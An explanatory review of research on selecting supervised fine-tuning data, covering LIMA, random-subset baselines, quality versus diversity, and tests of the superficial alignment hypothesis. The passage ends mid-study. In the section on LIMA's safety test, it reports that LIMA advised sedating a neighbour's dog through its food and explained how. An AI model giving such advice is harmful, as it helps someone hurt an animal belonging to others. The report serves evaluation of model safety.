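# Choosing Supervised Fine-Tuning Data: Quality, Diversity and Random Sampling since LIMA

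## Supervised fine-tuning and the problem of choosing its data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage of training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Developers collect example prompts, pair each with a response they would want from the model, and train the model to reproduce those responses. SFT on instructions is also called instruction tuning. Public collections can now exceed a million pairs. Other models generated much of this data, and not all of it is good. Data selection means choosing a small part of a collection for training, in the hope that it will work as well as the whole collection or better.

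That hope grew considerably when *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) reported training a strong assistant on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Dozens of selection methods followed, but later comparisons found that many of them do no better than a random sample of the same size. To understand why, we first need to look at what SFT does to a model.

### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to give a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The result is a base model. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) describe base models as essentially text-completers in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. This makes them a poor fit for someone who wants a question answered. A base model may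 well continue a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

SFT keeps the next-token machinery and changes the text. One example, from a copy of the Alpaca dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and the response "The capital of France is Paris." The model receives both, but the training loss counts only the response. Write $P$ for the prompt, $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for the tokens of the response and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The loss on one example is then

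$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(r_j \mid P, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1})$$

The first term depends on the probability the model gives to "The" right after the prompt, the second on the probability of "capital" after the prompt plus "The", and so on to the full stop. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it would add about 0.11. Training lowers the total over all the examples in the set. An example with a 500-token response adds fifty times as many terms to that total as one with a ten-token response.

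Leaving the prompt out of the loss is a convention, and it may not be the best choice. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and response tokens, and the usual weighting did not give the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weighting scored 6.55% higher on average, in relative terms. That figure probably overstates the gain, since it comes from picking the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks used to measure the gain. Work on data selection generally still uses the conventional loss and varies the examples.

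### When more was better

Early work had good reason to collect large amounts of data. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing research datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on up to 30,000 examples per dataset. The resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when tested on types of task absent from its training, with no worked examples in the prompt. Scores on unseen tasks kept rising as the team added more groups of tasks to the training data, with no sign of levelling off.

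Others scaled this up. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,616 tasks with 5 million examples from 88 contributors. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) merged that set with several others into 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples.

The gains came mostly from adding more kinds of task, though. Wang and colleagues varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately. Performance improved steadily as they added tasks, but adding examples per task stopped helping at 64, or roughly 48,000 examples across their 757 English training tasks.

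The price of fine-tuning data fell sharply in March 2023, when Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from 175 human-written pairs and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 similar ones for under $500. They fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on the result in three hours. When five team members compared its answers blind with those of text-davinci-003, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. This is weak evidence that the two models were equally good, because there were few comparisons and the judges had helped make Alpaca. The team itself warned that the evaluation was limited. But anyone could now copy the method. The data also had visible faults, and a cleaned version without the problematic examples soon circulated alongside the original.

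There had already been hints that a few examples might be enough. Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, fine-tuned models of up to 3 billion parameters on 12 tasks, using 32 to 2,048 examples per task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, an 800-million-parameter model scored 65.0% with 32 examples and 77.0% with 128. GPT-3, more than 200 times its size, scored 77.5% with examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. On TriviaQA, where the model must recall facts without a passage to read, the same small model scored 12.0% with 32 examples and 10.7% with 2,048, while GPT-3 scored 71.2%.

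Kirstain and colleagues conjecture that a few examples can teach a model how to solve a task with a narrow range of answers, while facts have to come from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues later cited this work when they argued that a fairly small set of examples could be enough to fine-tune a good base model. This is a large extrapolation, because each model in the earlier study was trained and tested on a single task, whereas an assistant has to handle whatever people type.

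### The selection problem

Let $D$ be the pool, meaning the full collection of examples, and let $k$ be the budget, the number of examples the chosen subset may contain. Write $\theta(S)$ for the parameters that result from fine-tuning the base model on a subset $S$, and $\mathrm{Perf}$ for performance on later tests. The task is to find

$$S^{*} = \arg\max_{S \subseteq D,\; |S| \le k} \mathrm{Perf}(\theta(S))$$

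Nobody can solve this directly, because there are more than $10^{2100}$ ways to pick 1,000 examples from Alpaca's 52,000, and evaluating each one takes a training run. The later tests are also not fixed, since for a general assistant they stand in for everything users might want.

Practical methods therefore replace $\mathrm{Perf}$ with something cheaper. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of the field, split a method into a function $q$ that scores each example and a rule that turns scores into a subset. The simplest rule maximises the sum of the scores,

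$$S = \arg\max_{S' \subseteq D,\; |S'| \le k} \sum_{x \in S'} q(x)$$

which (if no score is negative) just means sorting the pool and keeping the top $k$. Another rule draws examples at random with probability proportional to $q(x)$. Give every example the same score and this second rule becomes plain random sampling, so the random baseline belongs to the same family as the methods it competes with. It is the member that uses no information about the examples at all.

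The pools in this literature differ a good deal. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested selection methods on the first four pools below, and in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested them on the last two.

| Pool | Examples | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 | Instructions and responses from text-davinci-003 |
| Dolly | 15,000 | Instructions and responses from employees of the software company Databricks |
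| FLAN | 15 million (88,000 in the version of Diddee and Ippolito) | Research datasets in the form of instructions |
| Evol-Instruct | 196,000 | ChatGPT's reworkings of a set of seed instructions |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | Over 1 million | Mostly machine-generated guides and chats from 16 sources, including maths and code |
| WildChat | 1 million | Real users' conversations with ChatGPT |

The problem has the same form today. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three public pools, a budget of 10,000 examples and six benchmarks.

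### Scoring an example and judging a set

An example's value depends on what else is in the subset, and adding up individual scores doesn't account for this. If the pool holds ten rewordings of the question about the capital of France, all clear and correct, each deserves a high score and a top-$k$ rule will take all ten, even though the last nine teach the model almost nothing. Some properties belong to single examples and others only to sets, but the field's vocabulary tends to blur this distinction. Qin and colleagues say that earlier studies used "quality", "diversity" and "importance" more or less interchangeably.

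A quality score is a number for one example on its own, meant to say how good it is for training. What it measures varies. Qin and colleagues have in mind clear instructions with correct, coherent and relevant responses. Xia and colleagues also count complexity, and the influence an example has on the trained model. A difficulty score is a quality score that ranks examples by how hard the model finds them, for instance by the loss on the response before any fine-tuning. (Qin and colleagues file difficulty under "importance" instead.)

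Diversity is how different the examples in a subset are from one another. Methods usually measure it on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. Coverage is how well the subset represents all the regions of the pool, and a diverse subset can have poor coverage. Suppose a pool contains 9,000 school maths problems and 1,000 other examples, each on a different subject. A subset of 500 of those other examples would be extremely diverse but would include no maths problems, which make up nine-tenths of the pool. A random subset of 500 would contain about 450 maths problems and 50 other examples, so it would be much less diverse but much more representative of the pool. The older literature on coresets aims for something like coverage. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a coreset as a representative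 subset that preserves the learning performance of the full dataset.

Selecting for high scores often conflicts with good coverage. According to *MADS* (2026), methods that rely on the model's own losses, probabilities or gradients tend to pick difficult examples over diverse ones. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) likewise warns that difficulty-based methods often choose redundant examples from a limited part of the data. This may happen because, if a base model is bad at one type of problem, examples of that type will crowd the top of the ranking.

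### Two kinds of test

Studies evaluate the trained model in one of two ways. The first is by preference, where a human or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which its response is preferred. AlpacaEval uses a model as the judge to compare responses to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference model. Model judges tend to favour longer answers, and a newer version of the AlpacaEval score is meant to correct for this.

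The second kind uses questions with answers that a program can check. Five benchmarks come up again and again:

- GSM8K has grade-school maths word problems.
- MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, from law to physics.
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) has 23 tasks that call for several steps of reasoning.
- HumanEval has short programming problems, and the usual score is the share that the model's first attempt solves.
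- IFEval has about 500 prompts with requirements that software can verify, such as a word limit.

Comparisons of SFT data can depend heavily on the benchmark. When Xia and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen2-7B on all of OpenHermes, its strict IFEval score rose from 28.8 to 40.9, while its MMLU score fell from 70.2 to 68.5. If SFT barely changes a benchmark score, that score is a poor way to distinguish good subsets from bad ones. In Diddee and Ippolito's experiments, AlpacaEval win rates and IFEval accuracy were at best weakly correlated across selection methods, and the correlation was close to negative at the largest budget.

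### Why the control is a random subset

Papers on data selection commonly present it as a success when a model trained on a selected subset, say 10,000 examples, beats one trained on the whole pool, as Diddee and Ippolito point out. But this comparison changes both which examples the model trains on and how many. The selection method may have found the good examples, or any 10,000 might have worked as well, because the extra data was redundant or the training settings suited a small set better. Comparing against a random subset of the same size holds the number fixed, so any remaining difference comes from the choice of examples.

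A random subset can score higher than the full pool it was drawn from. Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on all of OpenHermes and got 80.1% on GSM8K. They got 80.4% with 10,000 examples, about 1% of the pool, chosen by SelectIT, a method in which the model rates its own training data. Five random subsets of the same size scored between 81.7% and 83.5%, so SelectIT beat the full pool but did worse than every random subset. Averaged over all the tests, though, the full pool stayed ahead of all five random subsets. Diddee and Ippolito also saw random subsets beat the full pool in several settings, and they suspect this is partly because nobody had tuned the training settings for the full pool.

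Comparing a method with one random subset is not enough either, because scores can vary by a couple of points between draws. Across Xia and colleagues' five random draws, average scores ranged from 57.0 to 59.3 with Qwen2-7B and from 51.6 to 54.0 with Llama3-8B. On HumanEval alone, the Llama3 scores ranged from 42.1 to 49.0. A one-point gain over a single random subset may therefore only reflect an unlucky draw.

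"Random" also needs defining when a pool combines several datasets. A uniform draw selects every example with equal probability, so a dataset that makes up 60% of the pool makes up about 60% of the subset. A balanced draw selects the same number of examples from each dataset. When the datasets differ greatly in size, these are quite different baselines, and a method can do better than one and worse than the other.

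Finally, a random draw is free, so a selection method that only matches it wastes the money spent running it. Selection can cost more than training on the full dataset. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on all of Alpaca costs $15.60 in rented computing. Running two popular selection methods on the same data costs $33.80 and $111.15, before any training on the chosen subset.

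## The LIMA experiment: 1,000 curated examples

LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", is Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA, fine-tuned on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Zhou and colleagues did no further training, not even the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that OpenAI had used on its own models. RLHF trains a model on people's preferences between responses. They reasoned that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, so fine-tuning mostly has to teach it how to address users, and a small set of examples could be enough for that. They called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis.

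### Building the set

The examples came from six sources:

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) | How the team chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | Top answers that passed automatic filters |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 | The same |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | A category first, then an article within it |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 | By hand, from the most upvoted posts |
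| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 | One random example from each of 50 tasks, lightly edited |
| The authors | 200 | 334 | Written for the purpose |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on the answers. The team discarded five niche sites and split the rest into 75 on science and technology and 99 on everything else, from cooking to travel. They then drew 200 examples from each group with a "temperature" of 3. In the usual form of this technique, a site with $n_i$ questions gets a share of the draws proportional to

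$$n_i^{1/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ each site's share is proportional to its number of questions, and as $\tau$ grows the shares become more equal across sites. At $\tau = 3$, a site with 1,000 times as many questions as another supplies only ten times as many examples. Programming, by far the most popular topic, therefore couldn't crowd out the rest.

Within each site, the team took the highest-scoring questions whose titles made sense on their own, and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. A program then dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. It also removed links and images but kept code blocks and lists. These filters select for readers' approval, length and style, and they account for correctness only to the extent that voters did.

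wikiHow needed less work, because moderators already hold its how-to articles to a high standard. The title became the prompt and the article became the response, with "This article" changed to "The following answer". Reddit needed more, since the most upvoted replies there tend to be jokes. The team picked 150 short stories and poems by hand and kept another 70 Reddit questions, without their answers, for testing.

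The authors wrote the last 200 examples, covering whatever interested them or their friends. They kept to one tone, and many of their answers first acknowledge the question and then address it. Preliminary experiments had suggested that this consistency helped. Thirteen of the training prompts are requests for something harmful to some degree, and the responses are partial or full refusals that explain why.

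The set was meant to combine varied prompts with uniform responses, though less of the response text was uniform than this suggests. wikiHow supplied a fifth of the examples but, going by average lengths, about half of the response text. The authors' own answers made up about a tenth of that text.

The 1,000 examples also did not come from a single pool. The team chose good websites, filtered what they found, sampled across topics and wrote the rest, so no random subset could serve as a control for the whole set. One could for the Stack Exchange part, and the team ran a similar comparison on a smaller model.

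### Training

Training ran for 15 epochs, or passes through the data. With 32 examples per update, an epoch took about 31 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$. The team added a new token to mark the end of each speaker's turn and cut off texts after 2,048 tokens.

Deciding when to stop training was harder. The usual guide is perplexity on held-out text, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't trained on, and a rise normally means the model is overfitting. LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples did rise during training, but so did the quality of its responses, as graded by ChatGPT. So Zhou and colleagues used 50 development prompts to pick a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs. This was reasonable, but it gave LIMA some human tuning that they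 don't describe for the Alpaca model they trained as a comparison.

### The human study

The main test compared LIMA with five other models on 300 prompts. Each model gave one response per prompt. Crowd workers then saw LIMA's response beside a rival's and chose one of three options: the first was significantly better, the second was, or neither was. The team repeated the whole exercise with GPT-4 as the judge. Zhou and colleagues reported these percentages:

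| Opponent | LIMA wins | Tie | LIMA loses | Wins plus ties | Win / tie / loss with GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 43 | 19 / 15 / 66 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 46 | 14 / 23 / 63 |
| Bard (Google) | 33 | 25 | 42 | 58 | 27 / 26 / 47 |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44 | 21 | 35 | 65 | 54 / 23 / 23 |
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 74 | 64 / 19 / 17 |

The paper's abstract reports how often LIMA's responses were equivalent to or strictly preferred over those of GPT-4, Bard and DaVinci003. The figure for GPT-4 is 43%, but this measure counts every tie in LIMA's favour. By the same measure, GPT-4's responses were equivalent to or preferred over LIMA's in 82% of cases. Excluding ties, LIMA won 24% of its comparisons with GPT-4, 31% with Claude, 44% with Bard, 56% with DaVinci003 and 67% with Alpaca.

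A critical forum post, *MetaAI*, handled the ties differently, assuming that the strength of a judge's preference follows a normal distribution and that weak preferences produce ties. That gives LIMA 29% against GPT-4 and 54% against DaVinci003, so the method of handling ties makes little difference. LIMA was well behind the two strongest models and clearly ahead of Alpaca.

The results in the middle of the table are less certain. LIMA beat DaVinci003 on 44% of the 300 prompts and lost on 35%, which is 132 wins and 105 losses. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. LIMA's loss to Bard is about as uncertain. Judges also disagreed with each other fairly often. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement on 50 comparisons, giving a full point when two judges agreed and half a point when only one of them chose a tie. Pairs of crowd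 workers scored 82%, and GPT-4 paired with crowd workers scored 78%, so GPT-4 agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

Of the models compared with LIMA, Alpaca 65B is the most useful for studying data selection because it started from the same base model, while the others also differ in pretraining. But Alpaca's data differs from LIMA's in much more than size. A model wrote Alpaca's examples, some of them are faulty, and the responses are much shorter. LIMA's win shows that its 1,000 examples worked better than Alpaca's 52,000, but it doesn't show that using fewer examples or choosing them carefully helped. To test that, the study would have needed a model trained on 1,000 random Alpaca examples.

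The prompts are another weak point. Two groups of authors each wrote 250 of them. Group A's went into the training and development sets, and 230 of Group B's made up most of the test set. Zhou and colleagues admit in a footnote that the groups had been in significant contact beforehand and had come to share some assumptions. LIMA may therefore have had an advantage on test prompts that resembled its training data.

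A later result suggests that this advantage wasn't decisive, at least against DaVinci003. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, reported that LIMA had a 62.7% win rate against the same OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, whose prompts the LIMA team hadn't written. GPT-4 was the judge. Five of these researchers had also worked on LIMA, so the check isn't fully independent.

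### Tests the team graded by hand

Preferences only show which response is better, and both could be bad. So Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's responses against the prompts' requirements, rating 25 as excellent, 19 as a pass and 6 as a fail. For 43 of these 50 prompts, the training set contained something similar in format, such as another request for advice or another letter. To test LIMA on unfamiliar requests, they added 13 more unfamiliar prompts to the remaining seven. Of the 20 responses, 9 were excellent, 7 passed and 4 failed. These results are slightly worse, but each response accounts for five percentage points, so a test this small could easily have missed a substantial drop.

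The safety test was even smaller, with 30 sensitive prompts. LIMA responded safely to 24 of them, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It tended to fail when the intent was implicit. In one case, a user annoyed by a neighbour's barking dog proposed slipping something into its food, and LIMA recommended a sedative and explained how to give it. According to the forum post, nobody tested the other models on these 30 prompts, so it is unclear whether 80% is good. The result does show that 13 examples were enough for LIMA to refuse some requests, but not to do so reliably.

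LIMA was also tested on conversation, although each of its 1,000 training examples consists of one prompt and one response. It could converse to some extent and refer back to earlier turns, but in 6 of 10 live conversations it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then collected 30 dialogues, writing ten themselves and adapting 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and fine-tuned the base model again on all 1,030 examples. In ten new conversations based on the same prompts, the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Comparing whole conversations, they judged the new model significantly better in seven and equal in three.

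Early versions of LIMA also struggled with structured documents, where the prompt specifies the parts an answer should have. The team added six examples of this kind, such as a product page with named sections. LIMA could then write a marketing plan with the five parts a user had asked for, although the training data contained no marketing plans.

The authors graded the conversations themselves and do not report hiding from graders which version they were talking to. Even so, generous grading is unlikely to explain a drop from 15 failures to 1. Adding a few examples of a kind of task missing from the training data can evidently make a model much better at it.

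### Diversity, quality and quantity at 7 billion parameters

None of this separates the effect of choosing examples well from the effect of choosing few. Zhou and colleagues tried to separate them with ablations, which change one ingredient at a time. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to save computing, and 2,000 examples instead of 1,000 because training was more stable. Each model answered every test prompt five times, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) graded the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

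The reference model, trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers, scored 3.83. To test diversity, the team compared it with a model trained on wikiHow articles, where the responses are also good but every prompt is a "how to" question. That model scored 3.49. To test quality, they trained a model on Stack Exchange answers without any quality or style filters, and it scored 3.33.

The diversity comparison is the weaker of the two because it changes the source along with the diversity. wikiHow articles are more than three times as long as the filtered answers and differ in purpose and layout. Any of this could have lowered the score, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may confound the result. The comparison also tests a specific kind of diversity, variety in the type of request. The articles lack this variety, but wikiHow covers a huge range of subjects, and the team drew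 from all 19 of its categories if they followed their usual procedure.

The quality comparison is much better controlled, because the two sets came from the same network of sites, had the same size, and differed only in filtering. The unfiltered set is close to what later papers call a random baseline. The model trained on the filtered set scored half a point higher on a six-point scale, a difference LIMA reports as significant.

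This result may not generalise, because the unfiltered pool was raw forum text. People had written it for each other, with asides, replies to other posts and answers of a line or two. An assistant trained to imitate such text will pick up habits that users dislike, and simple filters can prevent the worst of them. Most pools in later work already consist of polished answers in an assistant's style, so a filter has much less to remove.

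The grader may also have favoured the same features as the filters. Its instructions describe a grade of 3 as relevant, clear and complete but possibly lacking in detail, while the top grade requires explicit use of headings, bullet points or numbered lists. The filters had removed every answer under 1,200 characters while preserving lists. Part of the half point may therefore be a reward for length and layout, and the experiment had no second judge to check this. The confidence intervals don't account for this possible bias. They also don't cover chance variation in which examples were drawn, since the team describes only one trained model for each set.

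To test the effect of quantity, the team trained models on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples, and scores stayed flat across this 16-fold increase. In a July 2023 talk on the work, lead author Chunting Zhou explained that adding more Stack Exchange data increases neither the variety of tasks nor the quality of the data. The dialogue experiment fits this explanation, since adding 30 dialogues greatly improved how LIMA handled conversation, while adding 30,000 similar Stack Exchange answers did not measurably improve the 7-billion-parameter model.

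But the plateau was found in data from one source, and performance doesn't always level off as high-quality data is added. Li, Yu and colleagues took 502,000 passages of web text, had a model write an instruction that each passage would answer, and had a model rate the resulting pairs out of five. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on increasingly large samples. Adding unrated pairs didn't help, but adding highly rated ones kept raising the win rate against text-davinci-003. Li and colleagues call this "a contrasting observation" to the claim that a few thousand good examples are enough. Their 65-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on about 45,000 examples, scored 83.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 62.7% for LIMA.

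The two results are compatible if adding passages from all over the web keeps introducing new kinds of request and adding Stack Exchange data doesn't. Neither team tested that directly, which would require varying diversity and quantity separately while holding quality fixed. Still, it's hard to call 1,000 examples sufficient when they produced a good assistant but more data of the right sort produced a better one.

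Zhou and colleagues argued for both quality and diversity. They concluded from their ablations that results depend on the diversity of the prompts as long as the responses stay good, and in the talk Chunting Zhou named high quality and high diversity as the keys to success. To build LIMA's dataset, they sampled across topics and then looked for the best answers in each, whereas a method that keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring examples selects for quality without ensuring diversity.

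### The authors' limits and the missing comparisons

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that writing and curating such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up. They also note that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response. In the talk, Chunting Zhou added that LIMA was weak at coding and maths, partly because the base model had seen too little of either and partly because the 1,000 examples contained few good ones. Without experts, it was also hard to judge whether specialised answers were true.

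The paper reports no results on standard benchmarks, which would have exposed some of these weaknesses. The forum post treats this omission as a serious failing. Commenters replied that this sort of fine-tuning was unlikely to improve scores on a test like MMLU, and that human judgement is generally more informative than most benchmarks. Both replies have some merit, but a model that pleases judges can still be worse at answering questions, so it's useful to check.

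Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of test in *LIMIT*. They fine-tuned two open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's examples and on two larger collections of 56,000 to 59,000 examples designed for good benchmark scores. The models trained on LIMA's data did better when GPT-4 judged their answers, but worse on a suite of 34 benchmarks. GPT-4 judged answers to LIMA's own 300 test prompts, which probably favoured LIMA's data, much as the benchmarks favoured the larger collections.

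Jha and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples from the larger collections. These models did about as well on the benchmarks as models trained on the full collections, but GPT-4 rated them poorly. So a small number of examples was enough for either kind of test, with or without careful curation, provided that the examples resembled the test. Combining LIMA's 1,000 examples with 1,000 from a larger collection gave good results on both kinds of test. LIMA's examples were probably good for a particular purpose, writing long answers to open-ended questions, since this result is hard to explain if they were simply better than the others.

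Careful curation may not have been necessary even for that purpose. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the 1,000 longest responses from standard datasets could beat fine-tuning on LIMA's set when language models judged the outputs.

Two years after LIMA, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) compared its data with Alpaca's at equal size in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*. They fine-tuned ten base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,000 random examples from each of ten datasets, then evaluated them on 12 tests, ten with fixed answers and two judged by a model. LIMA's data brought no substantial gain over 1,000 random examples from Alpaca or from UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated by ChatGPT.

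This experiment provides the control that the original study lacked. Its result was unfavorable to LIMA, but the experiment may be flawed. The public release, GAIR's *Dataset for LIMA*, has 1,030 training examples and 300 test prompts without answers. Harada and colleagues list LIMA as having 1,330 examples, the sum of the two. If they drew their 1,000 LIMA examples from all 1,330, more than a fifth of their sample had no response to learn from.

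## The superficial alignment hypothesis and its tests

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA to test their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and abilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining. Alignment, which here means turning a base model into an assistant, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In pretraining text, a question can be followed by an encyclopedia entry, a rude forum reply or another exam question. On this view, the base model can already write a good answer and fine-tuning gets it to do so reliably, so a few examples might be enough.

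*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) splits the hypothesis into three claims: that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, that later training is largely about style and adds no new capabilities, and that a small number of examples saturates performance on a task. This version is stricter than the original, in which knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining and more data could still help.

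Either claim could also be true without the other. A model might already have all the knowledge it needs and still require thousands of examples to learn a complicated format, or it might learn a simple new skill from fifty. So we can't conclude that fine-tuning teaches only format because a few examples are enough, or that more examples add knowledge because they help.

### Comparing an assistant with its base model

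Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for direct evidence by comparing models token by token. They gave 1,000 prompts to Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta made from the base model Llama-2-7b using SFT and RLHF, and had it always choose its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Two other pairs of models, in which the tuned model was trained only with SFT, gave similar results.

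The tokens outside the top three were mostly words that organise a response or decline a request, such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "cannot". Words that carried the facts were usually the base model's top-ranked token. The two models differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on.

This fits the hypothesis well, but counting tokens can make the difference look smaller than it is. The base model was predicting each token from text the assistant had already written, and most tokens in any text are easy to predict from the ones before. In a 200-token response, 7.8% is about 16 tokens that the base model would have been unlikely to write, and a single token can determine whether an answer is right.

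Lin and colleagues then tried to make an assistant without any further training. Their method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens before the user's question, consisting of general instructions and three sample questions with answers in the style of ChatGPT. Each answer has a friendly opening, a list and a short summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses to 1,000 test prompts from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the official assistant based on the same model. With Llama-2-70b the scores were 4.74 and 4.67. The smaller Llama-2-7b scored 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below its official assistant's 4.47. It scored only 3.18 when the examples were plainly written and the general instructions were left out.

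A prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, so any ability it brings out must already have been there. It is less clear how much ability URIAL brings out. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to a question and a follow-up out of ten. Llama-3-8B averaged 5.75 with URIAL, compared with 7.86 for the official assistant version of the model. Llama-3-70B averaged 6.40 with URIAL, compared with 8.74 for its assistant version. Much of the gap came from the follow-up questions, which URIAL's examples don't include.

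Zhao and colleagues also found that some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings, the rules for picking each token from the model's probabilities. With those settings, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions with no examples in its prompt, and 7.00 with URIAL. This is good evidence that the base model could already follow instructions, and that the examples contributed less than the original results suggested. Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and work as an interactive agent might still need fine-tuning.

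### Models that imitate ChatGPT

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, released in the same month as LIMA, warned about tests that reward style. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) collected more than 80,000 public examples of ChatGPT's output and fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on them. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

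The imitation of style was close to perfect. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untuned LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a second ChatGPT response. But accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter one, while ChatGPT scored 31%. When asked about a reinforcement learning technique, the imitator used the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

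Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning trains the model to extract the knowledge it already has. Their results support the claim about knowledge but cast doubt on the kind of preference test on which LIMA did so well. The fall in accuracy may overstate the damage, though. An answer on Natural Questions counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model trained to chat may lose credit for a correct answer by putting it in a paragraph.

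They also tried 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions. These examples, which resembled the test, raised accuracy to 22% and 27%, a gain the far larger collection did not produce. They may have taught the models some facts, or taught them to state briefly facts they had already learned, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

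### Does performance level off?

Raghavendra and colleagues measured how fast models improve at a task as they train on more examples of it. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data, starting from 100 examples, for four kinds of task: maths, coding, instruction following and questions that need two facts in a row. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ according to a power law,

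$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. A larger $b$ means a flatter curve. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K they fitted $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$, with $P$ in per cent. Doubling the data then multiplies accuracy by $2^{1/7.66}$, or about 1.09, and the curve passes through 48% at 1,000 examples and 62% at 7,500.

Maths performance hadn't saturated. Coding came much closer to saturating, with $b = 23.43$ for the same model, which gives about 33% at 100 examples and 40% at 10,000. Each curve was fitted to only a handful of dataset sizes, and a power law can't hold indefinitely because scores can't exceed 100%. The maths curve would reach that limit at around 280,000 examples.

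They then compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained on 1,000 examples. LIMA-1k was trained on LIMA's data, and Task-1k was trained on examples of the task being tested. They tested both on GSM8K and on SubQA, whose questions take two steps to answer. For example, one question requires identifying an actress from a film role and then finding which government post she held. GPT-4o judged which response was better, using the instructions from the LIMA paper.

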